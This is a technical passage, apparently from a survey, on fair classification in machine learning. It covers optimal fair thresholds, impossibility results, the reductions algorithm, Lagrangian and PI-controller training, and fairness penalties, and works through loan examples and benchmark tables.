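Here p is the share of all applicants who belong to the group, and r is the share who belong to it and would repay. In the loan example, p is 0.5 for both groups, r_A is 0.3 and r_B is 0.15. With λ = 0.05, the thresholds for A and B are 0.55 and 0.45 under demographic parity, and about 0.545 and 0.429 under equal opportunity. This λ is on a different scale from Menon and Williamson's. The lender raises λ from zero until the gap between the groups is no larger than δ.

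The lender can't do better than this. Suppose the demographic parity thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 equalise the acceptance rates. The next applicant in group A has a 55% chance of repaying, so accepting them raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The next applicant in group B has a 45% chance, so accepting them lowers it by 0.1. To keep the rates equal, the lender has to accept one more person from each group or one fewer from each, and either way the expected number of correct decisions stays the same.

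Zeng and colleagues derived their thresholds from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms. They also prove that as the tolerance shrinks, each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Equalized odds needs two adjustable numbers instead of one. If many applicants have a score exactly at the threshold, the lender may have to choose among them by lottery. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives the form of the optimum for classifiers with more than two possible answers.

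Sharma and colleagues show that for demographic parity, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population. In the loan example, λ = 0.5 gives thresholds of 1 and 0, so the lender would reject all of group A and accept all of group B. The λ that gives equal acceptance rates must therefore be below 0.5, and repeatedly halving the search interval finds it. Sharma and colleagues use this method to estimate the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness that any classifier could achieve on a dataset, so that developers can tell how far their own models fall short.

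Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, reach the same optimum by reversing some of the model's decisions. Each applicant gets a "bias score", which is how much reversing their decision would change the gap between groups, divided by the model's confidence in that decision. For demographic parity, the lender reverses the decisions with the largest bias scores until the gap is small enough.

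Suppose two accepted applicants each have an 80% chance of belonging to group A. The effect on the gap is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 for both. The first has a 55% chance of repaying, so the confidence is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 and the bias score is 1.2/0.1 = 12. The second has a 90% chance, so the confidence is 0.8 and the bias score is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The lender should reject the first applicant before the second, because doing so loses less accuracy for the same effect on the gap.

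The method does not require the lender to know anyone's group when it decides, but the lender does have to estimate it. A lender that avoids proxies for protected characteristics may find this no easier to accept than using the group itself. Equalized odds needs two bias scores per person, and decisions reversed under a loose limit may not stay reversed under a tighter one. When Chen and colleagues tightened the limit on the gap from 0.15 to 0.01 in an artificial example, they had to change some reversed decisions back to the original answer.

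### When the optimum is a constant

All these formulas describe the best classifier that meets the constraint, but none of them guarantees that it is useful. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an example with two groups and a single yes-or-no feature. Suppose the feature is whether the applicant has a steady job. With 800 applicants, their numbers become:

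| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, no steady job | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| Group 0, steady job | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Group 1, no steady job | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Group 1, steady job | 200 | 160 | 80% |

"Accept all" correctly classifies the 520 people who would repay, for an accuracy of 65%. The most accurate unconstrained rule rejects only the people in the first row, most of whom would default, and gets 550 decisions right, or 68.75%. But it rejects 135 of the 210 repayers in group 0 and none in group 1, so the true positive rates are 36% for group 0 and 100% for group 1.

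Equal opportunity requires the two rates to fall together. Suppose the lender starts from "accept all" and lowers both by one percentage point. In group 0, it must reject 2.1 repayers on average. The most accurate way to do this is to reject about 4.7 people from the first row, of whom about 2.6 would have defaulted. The lender gains about 0.47 correct decisions, or 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. In group 1, it must reject 3.1 repayers, and even in the weaker row that means rejecting 4.1 people, of whom only one would have defaulted. This loses about 2.1 correct decisions, or 0.26 points.

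The net effect is a loss of 0.2 points. Lowering the rates further reduces accuracy at least as quickly, because the lender has already rejected the people whose rejection reduced accuracy least. So no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than "accept all", even if it uses lotteries. "Accept all" also satisfies equalized odds, which is stricter, so it is the most accurate classifier under that criterion too. A similar calculation shows that it is also the most accurate under demographic parity.

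Pinzón and colleagues prove that, for any set of features with at least two possible values, there is a population in which every classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is at most as accurate as the best constant classifier. Their proof divides one group into a part where most people are negative and a part where most are positive, and makes the other group large and mostly positive. Rejecting people in the first part would improve accuracy, but equal opportunity would then require matching rejections in the large group, which would reduce accuracy by more.

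The loss of accuracy can be considerable. In a randomly generated example from the paper, 77% of people belong to the large group. The best unconstrained classifier is right about 86.5% of the time, but no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than "accept all", which is right 80.6% of the time.

The theorem depends on uncertainty in the labels. If the features determined exactly who would repay, a perfect classifier would satisfy equal opportunity, and accuracy and fairness would not conflict. In practice, the features rarely determine who will repay, since two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

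It also fits with Tang and Zhang's more encouraging result, because the two papers use different standards. Tang and Zhang require only that repayers have a better chance of a loan than defaulters. A classifier can meet that standard and still make more mistakes than "accept all" when most applicants would repay.

Two changes to the example would allow a better classifier. The first is to allow some unfairness. If the lender accepts a gap of ten percentage points between the true positive rates, it can reject some of the first row without rejecting anyone in group 1, which raises accuracy to about 65.6%. The second is to change the task loss, which in the calculation above counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a bad loan costs twice as much as a missed good one, lowering both true positive rates from 100% reduces the total cost, and the best classifier is no longer constant. It accepts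 people with steady jobs in group 0 and enough people with steady jobs in group 1 to match the true positive rate. If a bad loan costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a missed good one, the best classifier is constant again, but it rejects everyone.

Pinzón and colleagues also show that if each group contains some people whose chance of being positive is above 1/2 and some whose chance is below 1/2, then some classifier satisfies equal opportunity and is more accurate than any constant.

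The proof improves on the more accurate of the two constant classifiers. If that is "reject all", the lender accepts a small share of the people in each group whose probability of repaying is above 1/2, choosing the shares so that the true positive rates match. Each acceptance is more likely to be right than wrong, so accuracy rises. If "accept all" is more accurate, the lender instead rejects a small share of the people below 1/2 in each group. In the example with steady jobs, group 1 has nobody below 1/2, so rejecting anyone in it would lower accuracy.

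The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the model with true positive rates of 80% and 60% shows. In group B, only 18 of the 39 people it accepts would repay, so if the lender knows only the model's decisions, everyone in group B has a chance of repaying below 1/2. The adjusted classifier still reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 55% for the best constant. The condition guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. If everyone's chance of repaying is on the same side of 1/2, as can happen when defaults are rare, no classifier has a lower error rate than the best constant, with or without a fairness constraint.

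### When a useful fair classifier exists but no efficient method finds it

An individual fairness constraint covers every pair of people in the population, but a lender has to learn its classifier from a sample of past applicants. The classifier may treat all the similar pairs in the sample alike and still discriminate against a few people outside it.

In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona construct a case where this makes exact fairness useless in practice. The classification task is trivial, because one feature gives the correct answer for everyone. The difficulty lies entirely in the distances, which come in two versions:

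- **No constraint:** every two people are at distance 1, so the lender can treat them as differently as it likes, and the perfect classifier is fair.
- **Hidden counterparts:** each positive person has a secret counterpart who is negative, at distance 0. All other pairs are at distance 1. Any fair classifier has to treat the two counterparts alike, so on average it is wrong half the time.

The pairing comes from a cryptographic generator, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two versions, even with a full description of the distances. To meet the fairness constraint in the second version, an efficient algorithm has to output a classifier with an error rate close to 1/2. It therefore does the same in the first version, even though a perfect classifier is available there.

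The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a basic assumption of cryptography. The result does not apply to a learner with unlimited time, which could check every pair of people for every possible classifier. Rothblum and Yona concede that their distance measures are contrived. The result shows that no efficient method works for every distance measure, but one might work for the measures a regulator would choose.

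Their remedy is to relax the constraint. A classifier is approximately metric-fair if, for two people drawn at random from the population:

P(|s(x) − s(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α

At most a fraction α of pairs may violate the condition by more than a small margin γ. Unlike exact fairness, this property carries over from a large enough sample to the population.

Efficient methods cannot solve the problem when the constraint counts violations, so Rothblum and Yona limit the average size of the violations instead. If the average is at most α × γ, then at most a share α of pairs can exceed the limit by more than γ. For example, an average of 0.005 ensures that no more than 5% of pairs exceed the limit by more than 0.1. This makes it possible to search efficiently for the most accurate linear model, and a more elaborate version works for logistic regression. The resulting classifier is, up to a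 small error, at least as accurate as the best exactly fair one of the same type.

The hidden counterparts also show a weakness of the relaxation. Even in the second version, the perfect classifier passes the approximate test, because two people drawn at random are almost never counterparts. Yet every person in that population has a counterpart who is identical for the purposes of the decision and gets the opposite answer. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that approximate fairness protects groups that are large compared with α, but not particular individuals or very small groups.

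## How are fairness constraints enforced while a model is being trained?

Ordinary training minimises one number, the loss, and cannot keep a second number, such as a measure of unfairness, below a limit. The usual solution is to add a penalty to the loss, equal to the amount by which the model exceeds the limit multiplied by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight increases for as long as the model exceeds the limit.

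### A game between the model and the price

Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of δ between the groups' acceptance rates. The Lagrangian puts the error rate and the constraint into one formula:

L(f, λ) = error rate(f) + λ × (gap(f) − δ)

Researchers treat this as a game. One player chooses the classifier f to minimise L, and the other chooses the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to maximise L. The second player raises λ when the gap is above δ and lowers it when the gap is below δ, so λ ends up at zero if the gap stays below δ.

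The developer chooses the limit δ, and the game finds the weight λ. Someone who instead adds a fairness loss with a fixed weight has to choose λ directly. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, found limits easier for practitioners to specify. A limit keeps its meaning when others are added, while the weights on several penalties can interact in unexpected ways.

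The game may never settle on a single classifier. Suppose the lender has only two candidates: its original model, with an error rate of 20.5% and a gap of 0.33, and "reject all", with an error rate of 45% and no gap. If δ is 0.10, L is 0.205 + 0.23λ for the model and 0.45 − 0.10λ for "reject all". The two are equal when λ is about 0.74. When λ is lower, the first player picks the model, which violates the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.74, the first player switches to "reject all", and λ falls again.

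The average of these choices does settle. If the lender uses the model for a random 30% of applicants and rejects the rest, the gap is 0.10 and the error rate is 37.6%, which is the best the lender can do with these two candidates. This is why algorithms based on the game often return a mixture of classifiers.

### The reductions algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues turned the game into a training method that works with any learning algorithm that can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. They called it a "reduction" because it reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary training problems.

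The developer first writes the criterion as a list of inequalities that are linear in the acceptance rates. For demographic parity, no group's acceptance rate may be above the overall rate by more than a tolerance, or below it by more than the tolerance. With two groups, that makes four inequalities. Equalized odds needs eight, because it compares repayers and defaulters separately. Each inequality has its own price. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

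1. **Set the prices.** Each constraint k has a running total θ_k, which starts at zero. Its price is B × e^θ_k / (1 + the sum of e^θ over all constraints). B is a cap on the sum of the prices, and the 1 in the denominator leaves part of the cap unused.
2. **Turn the prices into costs.** The error rate and the acceptance rates are both averages over people, so the Lagrangian splits into a cost of accepting and a cost of rejecting each person in the training data.
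3. **Train a classifier on those costs.** The learner needs no information about the fairness criterion.
4. **Update the totals.** For each constraint, the algorithm adds a step size η times the violation to θ_k. The total falls if the constraint holds with room to spare. Because the price depends on the exponential of the total, this is called an exponentiated-gradient update.
5. **Average and check.** The current answer is a randomised classifier that picks one of the classifiers trained so far, with equal probability, for each applicant. The algorithm also averages the prices. It stops when neither player could improve its result by more than a small number ν (nu) by switching to its best reply to the other's average.

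### One round for demographic parity

In the loan example, the lender's original model accepts 58% of group A and 25% of group B. The groups are the same size, so the overall acceptance rate is 41.5%. The example uses B = 10, η = 0.2 and a tolerance of zero.

All the totals start at zero, so each of the four penalty weights is 10/5 = 2. For each group, the weight on accepting too many people cancels the weight on accepting too few, so the first round is ordinary training. Suppose it produces the original model, which accepts group A at 16.5 percentage points above the overall rate and group B at 16.5 points below it. The totals become 0.2 × 0.165 = 0.033 for the two violated constraints and −0.033 for the other two, and the weights become about 2.07 and 1.93, respectively.

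The net price is therefore 0.13 for group A and −0.13 for group B. The rule for the extra cost of accepting someone is:

Extra cost in group A = (net price of A) / (A's share of the data) − (sum of the net prices)

This is 0.13/0.5 − 0 = 0.26 in group A and −0.26 in group B. A mistake costs 1 as before, so the second round uses these costs:

| Person | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | What the learner sees |
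|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.26 | 1 | "Accept", with weight 0.74 |
| Group A, would default | 1.26 | 0 | "Reject", with weight 1.26 |
| Group B, would repay | −0.26 | 1 | "Accept", with weight 1.26 |
| Group B, would default | 0.74 | 0 | "Reject", with weight 0.74 |

Any learner that can weight its examples can use the last column. Each person's label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. If the extra cost in group A rose above 1, rejecting would have the lower cost even for someone who repays, so that person's training label would become "reject".

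If the model is given each applicant's group, it should now accept people in group A whose chance of repaying is above 63% and people in group B whose chance is above 37%. Otherwise, the best threshold depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to each group, as in Menon and Williamson's rule. The algorithm uses group membership only to set the training penalties, so the lender does not need to know an applicant's group when deciding on a loan, which is an advantage over Hardt and colleagues' adjustment.

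### What the algorithm guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the final mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best classifier that meets the constraints, and each constraint exceeds its tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.01 and B = 10, the allowed excess is about 0.10. Raising the cap B to about 100 reduces it to 0.01, but training takes longer because the maximum number of rounds grows with (B/ν)². This maximum grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so adding groups increases it only slightly. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because having fewer records increases the sampling error in their constraints.

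The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for any set of costs, but practical learners only find an approximation. The proof also guarantees nothing if the developer combines contradictory criteria.

A lender that does not want randomised decisions can use a simpler version when there are only two groups. For demographic parity, the penalty added in one group determines the penalty added in the other, so the developer can try a range of values, train one classifier for each and pick the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues thought would take too much computation.

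### The 2018 test

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the learners:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or gender and race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
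| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

The experiments used 75% of each dataset for training, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and the rest for measuring error and unfairness. The baselines were Hardt and colleagues' adjustment and, for demographic parity, also reweighting and relabelling (or "massaging") the training data.

The reductions algorithm matched or beat all three, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often gave models that were less accurate and less fair than another available model. Reweighting gave efficient models, but often with large disparities. Hardt and colleagues' adjustment made the disparity indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error rate than the reductions algorithm needed to do the same. Most of the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The error rate rose most, in relative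 terms, on the Dutch census.

All the methods could use group membership when making predictions, to keep the comparison fair to the adjustment method. The test therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the reductions algorithm would lose if the lender could not use group membership.

### Why the constant classifier is useful here

If no classifier could meet the constraints, the penalty weight on violations would keep rising throughout training. This doesn't happen with the main group fairness criteria, because a constant classifier satisfies them.

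It also limits how large the multiplier λ can get. In the loan example, L for "reject all" is 0.45 − λδ, since a gap of zero is below the limit by the full δ. With δ = 0.05, this is negative for any λ above 9. But the second player can always keep L at or above zero by setting λ to zero, because L is then just the error rate, which is never negative. So the average λ cannot exceed 9 once neither player can gain by changing. Cotter and colleagues prove more generally that if some model meets every constraint with a margin γ, the sum of the average multipliers is at most about the range of the task loss divided by γ. The error rate ranges from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.05 gives a bound of 20.

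With a tolerance of exactly zero, a constant classifier meets the constraint with no margin, and this argument gives no bound. Cotter and colleagues recommend allowing some slack because a larger set of permitted models makes training more stable. They prefer to set the slack as a fixed number of percentage points rather than as a ratio. Suppose each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate. A group may then be 2.5 points above an overall rate of 10%, but 10 points above an overall rate of 40%, so training can meet the constraint by producing more false positives for everyone.

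*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) describes a lender that learns whether applicants would repay only if it gives them loans. Its records therefore leave out the applicants it rejected, and a constraint that holds on those records may fail for the whole population. To avoid this, the paper's algorithm starts with a constant classifier that accepts everyone. This satisfies the fairness criterion, equal false positive rates, before the lender knows anything about the applicants. It then applies the reductions algorithm to the collected records to find better classifiers that are still fair.

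The lender gets this information by making some bad loans. Ignoring constant factors, for a million applicants the method could make about 1,000 more mistakes than the best fair classifier and exceed the permitted gap by about 0.03, or make about 10,000 more mistakes and exceed it by 0.01. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a substantially better trade-off in general.

### A surrogate for the model and the true rate for the price

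Training a neural network requires a smooth surrogate for the acceptance rate, but the game then constrains the surrogate instead of the rate itself.

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) introduces a "proxy-Lagrangian" method that uses the surrogate only to update the model, because that step requires measuring how the constraint changes with each parameter. Updating the Lagrange multiplier requires only checking whether the model violates the constraint and by how much, so the method uses the true rate for that step, calculated by counting decisions.

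Some methods replace the rate in a fairness constraint with a surrogate that is easier to optimise and never below the true rate. A model that keeps the surrogate within the limit therefore meets the real constraint, but the surrogate also rules out many acceptable models. Training can be treated as a game in which one player updates the model and the other raises a penalty weight while the constraint is violated. If both players use the surrogate, the weight keeps rising even after the model meets the real constraint. The second player can avoid this by using the true rate, so that the weight stops rising once the real constraint is met.

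They tested this on the Adult data with linear models. The true positive rate in each of four overlapping groups had to be at least 95% of the overall true positive rate. The table gives this ratio on the test data:

| Training method | Error rate | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Surrogate for both steps | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
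| Surrogate for the model's step only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

Using the surrogate in both steps overshot the target and raised the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. The proxy-Lagrangian method reached almost exactly 95% without measurably raising the error rate. It met all the limits on the training data and narrowly missed two of them on new people.

Because the players now have different objectives, the usual kind of equilibrium is very hard to compute. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind is enough if the player that sets the constraint weights follows a stricter rule. In hindsight, that player must not have been able to do better by consistently replacing one choice with another, such as penalising constraint 2 whenever it penalised constraint 1. In this version, the constraint weights and a weight on the task loss always add up to 1, so the weight on the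 task loss shrinks when the model violates a constraint. The final mixture picks a model more often if the task loss had a higher weight in its round, so models from rounds with serious violations have little influence.

A mixture of thousands of neural networks would be impractical. Cotter and colleagues show that a linear program can reduce the mixture to at most one more model than there are constraints, without making it worse. In the test on the Adult dataset, the linear program cut 100 saved models to three, and the smaller mixtures did better than the full ones.

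### Why neural networks oscillate

The proofs for neural networks assume a learner that can find the best model for any given Lagrange multipliers, the weights placed on the constraints. In practice, developers alternate small gradient steps on the network with updates to the multipliers, and keep the last network. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes this as the dominant approach to constrained deep learning. It adds almost no overhead, since there are few multipliers to store compared with a network's parameters.

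The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the fairness penalty, adjusts too late. It rises as long as the model violates the constraint, so it is highest when the model reaches the limit, and it pushes the model far past that limit. The multiplier then falls until the model violates the constraint again. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may get a model from either side of the limit.

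Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, used a rule from control engineering to steady the price. It takes account of whether the violation is growing or shrinking:

new price = old price + η × violation + ω × (violation − previous violation)

The updated Lagrange multiplier is set to zero if it would be negative. Suppose the gap was 0.10 above the limit and is now 0.06 above it. With η = 1 and ω = 2, the ordinary rule would raise the multiplier by 0.06. The new rule changes it by 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02, so the multiplier starts to fall before the model reaches the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues found that this reliably stabilised the multipliers, while momentum, a common remedy for unstable training, did not.

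An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, keeps the Lagrange multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. In a neural network, some good solutions are unstable under the ordinary Lagrangian, so gradient steps move away from them even when the multiplier has the right value. A large enough squared penalty also makes these solutions stable.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the control rule and the augmented Lagrangian are essentially the same method. They produce the same sequence of models when the constraints are equalities, and can reach the same solutions when the constraints are inequalities. Developers who used the control rule because it worked therefore now have a proof that it converges if training starts close enough to a solution. A larger ω dampens the oscillation more but can make the problem harder to solve numerically. The equivalence holds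 only if the model takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. In other cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

Constraints also make it harder to estimate how individual training records affected a model. Deleting a record can change both the loss and the set of models that meet the constraint, so the standard estimate of the deletion's effect may describe a model that violates the constraint. Wang, Rockafellar and Ban (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning*, corrected the estimate by accounting for which constraints have positive Lagrange multipliers. For image networks with fairness constraints, the corrected estimates were close to the results of retraining.

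### How well constrained training works on deep networks

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for the full problem developers face. A neural network's loss and constraints have many local minima and sharp corners, and each training step uses only a random sample of the data. Their benchmark compares methods that come close to having such a guarantee.

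One test used census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict whether income was above $50,000. The constraint limited the difference in average log loss between white and non-white people. A constant classifier generally violates this limit when base rates differ. An exception is the one that gives everyone a score of 0.5, since each person's log loss is then 0.69, so at least one model always meets the limit.

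Two of the methods were augmented Lagrangians, one of them with an extra term that keeps each update close to earlier ones. The "switching" method has no price. At each step, it reduces the violation if the model is over the limit and the task loss if it is not. The "Ghost" method solves a small constrained problem to choose each step. The averages over ten runs on the test data were:

| Method | Demographic parity disparity | Equalized odds disparity | Error rate |
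|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Switching | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |
| Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Augmented Lagrangian, smoothed | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |

The disparities are average distances from the mean of the two groups, so the gaps between the groups are twice as large. Kliachkin and colleagues judged the augmented Lagrangians the best compromise. The smoothed version reduced the equalized odds disparity by about 30%, and its error rate rose by less than the typical variation between runs. The plain version had the lowest demographic parity disparity, but its violation of sufficiency on the test data was more than three times that of the unconstrained model. None of the methods came close to equal acceptance rates, though the constraint did not require them.

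A second test used data from Virginia and five categories of marital status. A fixed penalty did about as well as the constrained methods there, but only after the researchers tuned its weight, and the results were sensitive to the weight they chose.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* extends the reductions algorithm to networks that choose among more than two answers. Under demographic parity, it sets a penalty for each combination of answer and group, so four answers and two groups need eight penalties. The network then trains on a version of log loss that weights each answer according to the penalties and the person's group. To avoid randomised predictions, the developer can fix the penalties at their averages and train one more network.

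In tests on four datasets, three of which had at least four possible answers, this method generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than four other methods that act during training. The comparison left out methods designed for two possible answers, including the original reductions algorithm. Combining this method with adjustments to the outputs after training usually gave results between those of the two approaches used alone.

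### Layers that make the predictions fair

A penalty encourages a network to meet a fairness constraint but does not force it to. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer that enforces the constraint. The layer replaces the network's scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores that meets the constraint, where "closest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes.

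Suppose a batch contains 100 people from each group, with average scores of 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and the averages have to be equal. The layer subtracts 0.15 from every score in group A and adds 0.15 to every score in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, this amounts to requiring a raw score of 0.65 in group A and 0.35 in group B. The layer therefore needs each person's group as an input, which raises the same objection as group-specific thresholds.

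A developer could make the same correction after training, but here the network trains with the layer in place. The layer cancels any part of an update that would only change the gap, and the network learns to be accurate with the correction applied.

Troxell and colleagues compared the layer with a correction after training and with fixed penalties. They trained five types of network to detect smiles in CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of faces, and to tell whether a person was over 30 in FairFace, which has over 100,000. All the methods met the limits on average scores. The layer was the most accurate in every case, and was 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than the later correction. With one type of network, Swin-T, the layer's accuracy was 91.8% on CelebA and 80.8% on FairFace, compared with 88.8% and 76.5% for the correction. Meeting the limits with penalties required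 such heavy ones that accuracy fell to about 50% on CelebA and 55% on FairFace. In a separate test on loan defaults, a heavily penalised model gave the same prediction for every business.

The layer's advantage was smaller in other tests. In a test of predicting employees' wages, its squared error was 0.0834, compared with 0.0838 for the later correction. Troxell and colleagues object that the correction lowered the predicted wages of 319 of the 1,200 employees, but the layer also shifts the network's raw outputs. On 32 artificial datasets, the layer had the lowest test loss in 22 to 27, depending on the batch sizes. It did worse on some of the datasets where predictions had to stay within a narrow range.

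The guarantee covers average scores, and groups with equal averages can still have different acceptance rates. It also depends on the batch, because a lender that decides on one application at a time has nobody from the other group to compare it with. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues return to a penalty for unfairness, which rises after batches that exceed the limit and falls after batches that don't. Single batches may then be unfair, but the average gap over many batches falls to the limit or below. In either version, an applicant's score can depend on who else is in the batch or on earlier batches, so two identical applications can get different scores on different days.

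## What happens to the model as the weight on fairness grows?

The simplest way to train for fairness is to minimise the task loss plus λ times the fairness loss, with λ chosen once and left fixed. Many researchers use weights that add up to one instead:

total loss = (1 − μ) × task loss + μ × fairness loss

The two forms have the same solutions, because dividing the second by 1 − μ gives the first with λ = μ/(1 − μ). A μ of 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 0.25, and a μ of 0.975 to a λ of 39. They differ only at μ = 1, where the task loss disappears. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) instead puts λ on the error rate and 1 − λ on the fairness loss, so a smaller λ means more weight on fairness.

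### An example that can be solved exactly

Suppose a lender has two equally common types of applicant, who repay with probability 0.8 and 0.4. It trains a model on squared error and adds a penalty of λ times the squared difference between the two types' scores, s and t. Apart from a constant, the total loss is:

½(s − 0.8)² + ½(t − 0.4)² + λ(s − t)²

The penalty depends only on the gap between the scores, g = s − t, so the average score stays at 0.6. The scores are then 0.6 + g/2 and 0.6 − g/2, and the loss becomes (g − 0.4)²/4 + λg². Its derivative is zero when:

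g = 0.4/(1 + 4λ)

The lender accepts anyone who scores above 0.5:

| λ | Scores | Gap | Squared error | Accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | First type | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.74, 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.203 | First type | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.71, 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.208 | First type | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.212 | Everyone | 40% |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.226 | Everyone | 40% |
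| 10 | 0.605, 0.595 | 0.01 | 0.238 | Everyone | 40% |

The scores change gradually as λ grows, but the decisions change only when λ passes 0.25. Above that weight, the second type's score is over 0.5, so the lender accepts everyone. Increasing λ further raises the squared error without changing any decisions. If the threshold were 0.7, the lender would instead reject everyone once λ exceeded 0.25, because the first type's score would fall below 0.7.

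### A very large weight still leaves the task loss in place

If the lender removes the task loss, only the fairness loss remains, and any two equal scores minimise it. Gradient descent moves the two scores towards each other at the same speed, so they meet at the average of their starting values. A model that starts with scores of 0.3 and 0.1 ends up giving everyone 0.2, and the lender rejects all its applicants even though 60% would repay.

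If the lender keeps the task loss and raises λ without limit, the scores also become equal, but the task loss determines their common value. A common score of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.24, while 0.2 has one of 0.40. In general, the model approaches the most accurate model with zero fairness loss. That model is a constant only if no model with zero fairness loss is more accurate than the best constant.

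In the example, the scores still differ slightly at any finite λ, but every input gets the same decision when λ is above 0.25.

A heavily weighted fairness loss can leave a useful model. In *Counterfactual fairness*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) tested values of μ from 0 to 0.975. Their penalty targets the direct effect of group membership, which is the difference in outcome between two people who belong to different groups but have the same values for every feature considered legitimate. Many accurate models, like constant ones, have no such effect. On the Adult census data, raising μ from 0 to 0.975 lowered a boosted-tree model's accuracy only from about 85% to 83%, while the demographic parity gap fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

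### When a penalty changes the best decision

*Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) shows when adding a fairness penalty to the task loss changes the best decisions for people whose outcome probabilities are known. A penalty that is equal for all decisions has no effect. Under mild conditions, any other penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged in every population only if it favours the same decisions on its own as the task loss does.

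A demographic parity loss fails this test, because accepting everyone always minimises it. Suppose there is one person from each group, with chances of repaying of 0.8 and 0.4, and the penalty is λ times the gap between their decisions instead of their scores. Accepting only the first person gives an expected error rate of 0.3 and a gap of 1, for a total of 0.3 + λ. Accepting both gives a total of 0.4, which is better once λ exceeds 0.1. From λ = 0.5, treating the two people alike is optimal whatever their chances, because changing one person's decision lowers the error rate by at most 0.5 and the resulting gap adds λ to the total.

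Finocchiaro also identifies two penalties that never change the best decisions:

- **Average task loss in each group.** Adding these averages gives errors in a small group more influence.
- **Distance from the true probability.** This penalises the difference between each person's decision and their chance of a positive outcome. Finocchiaro calls it calibration, but it is stricter than calibration within groups.

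Raising the weight on either penalty cannot make the decisions constant unless constant decisions were already the most accurate. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the best decision for each person. A simpler model has to make some mistakes that a more flexible one would avoid, and the penalties can then change which group bears them.

A demographic parity penalty also changes nothing if the most accurate rule already gives everyone the same decision. In a German lending dataset, 73% of applicants aged 25 or over and 58% of younger ones had a positive outcome. Both shares are above one half, so the most accurate decision for the average member is the same in both groups. Finocchiaro gives this as part of the reason the weight had little effect there. In a heart disease dataset, the shares were 75% and 45%, on opposite sides of one half, and accuracy tended to fall once μ exceeded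 0.3. Group averages are only a rough guide, since a model classifies individuals.

### Does every penalty lead to a constant?

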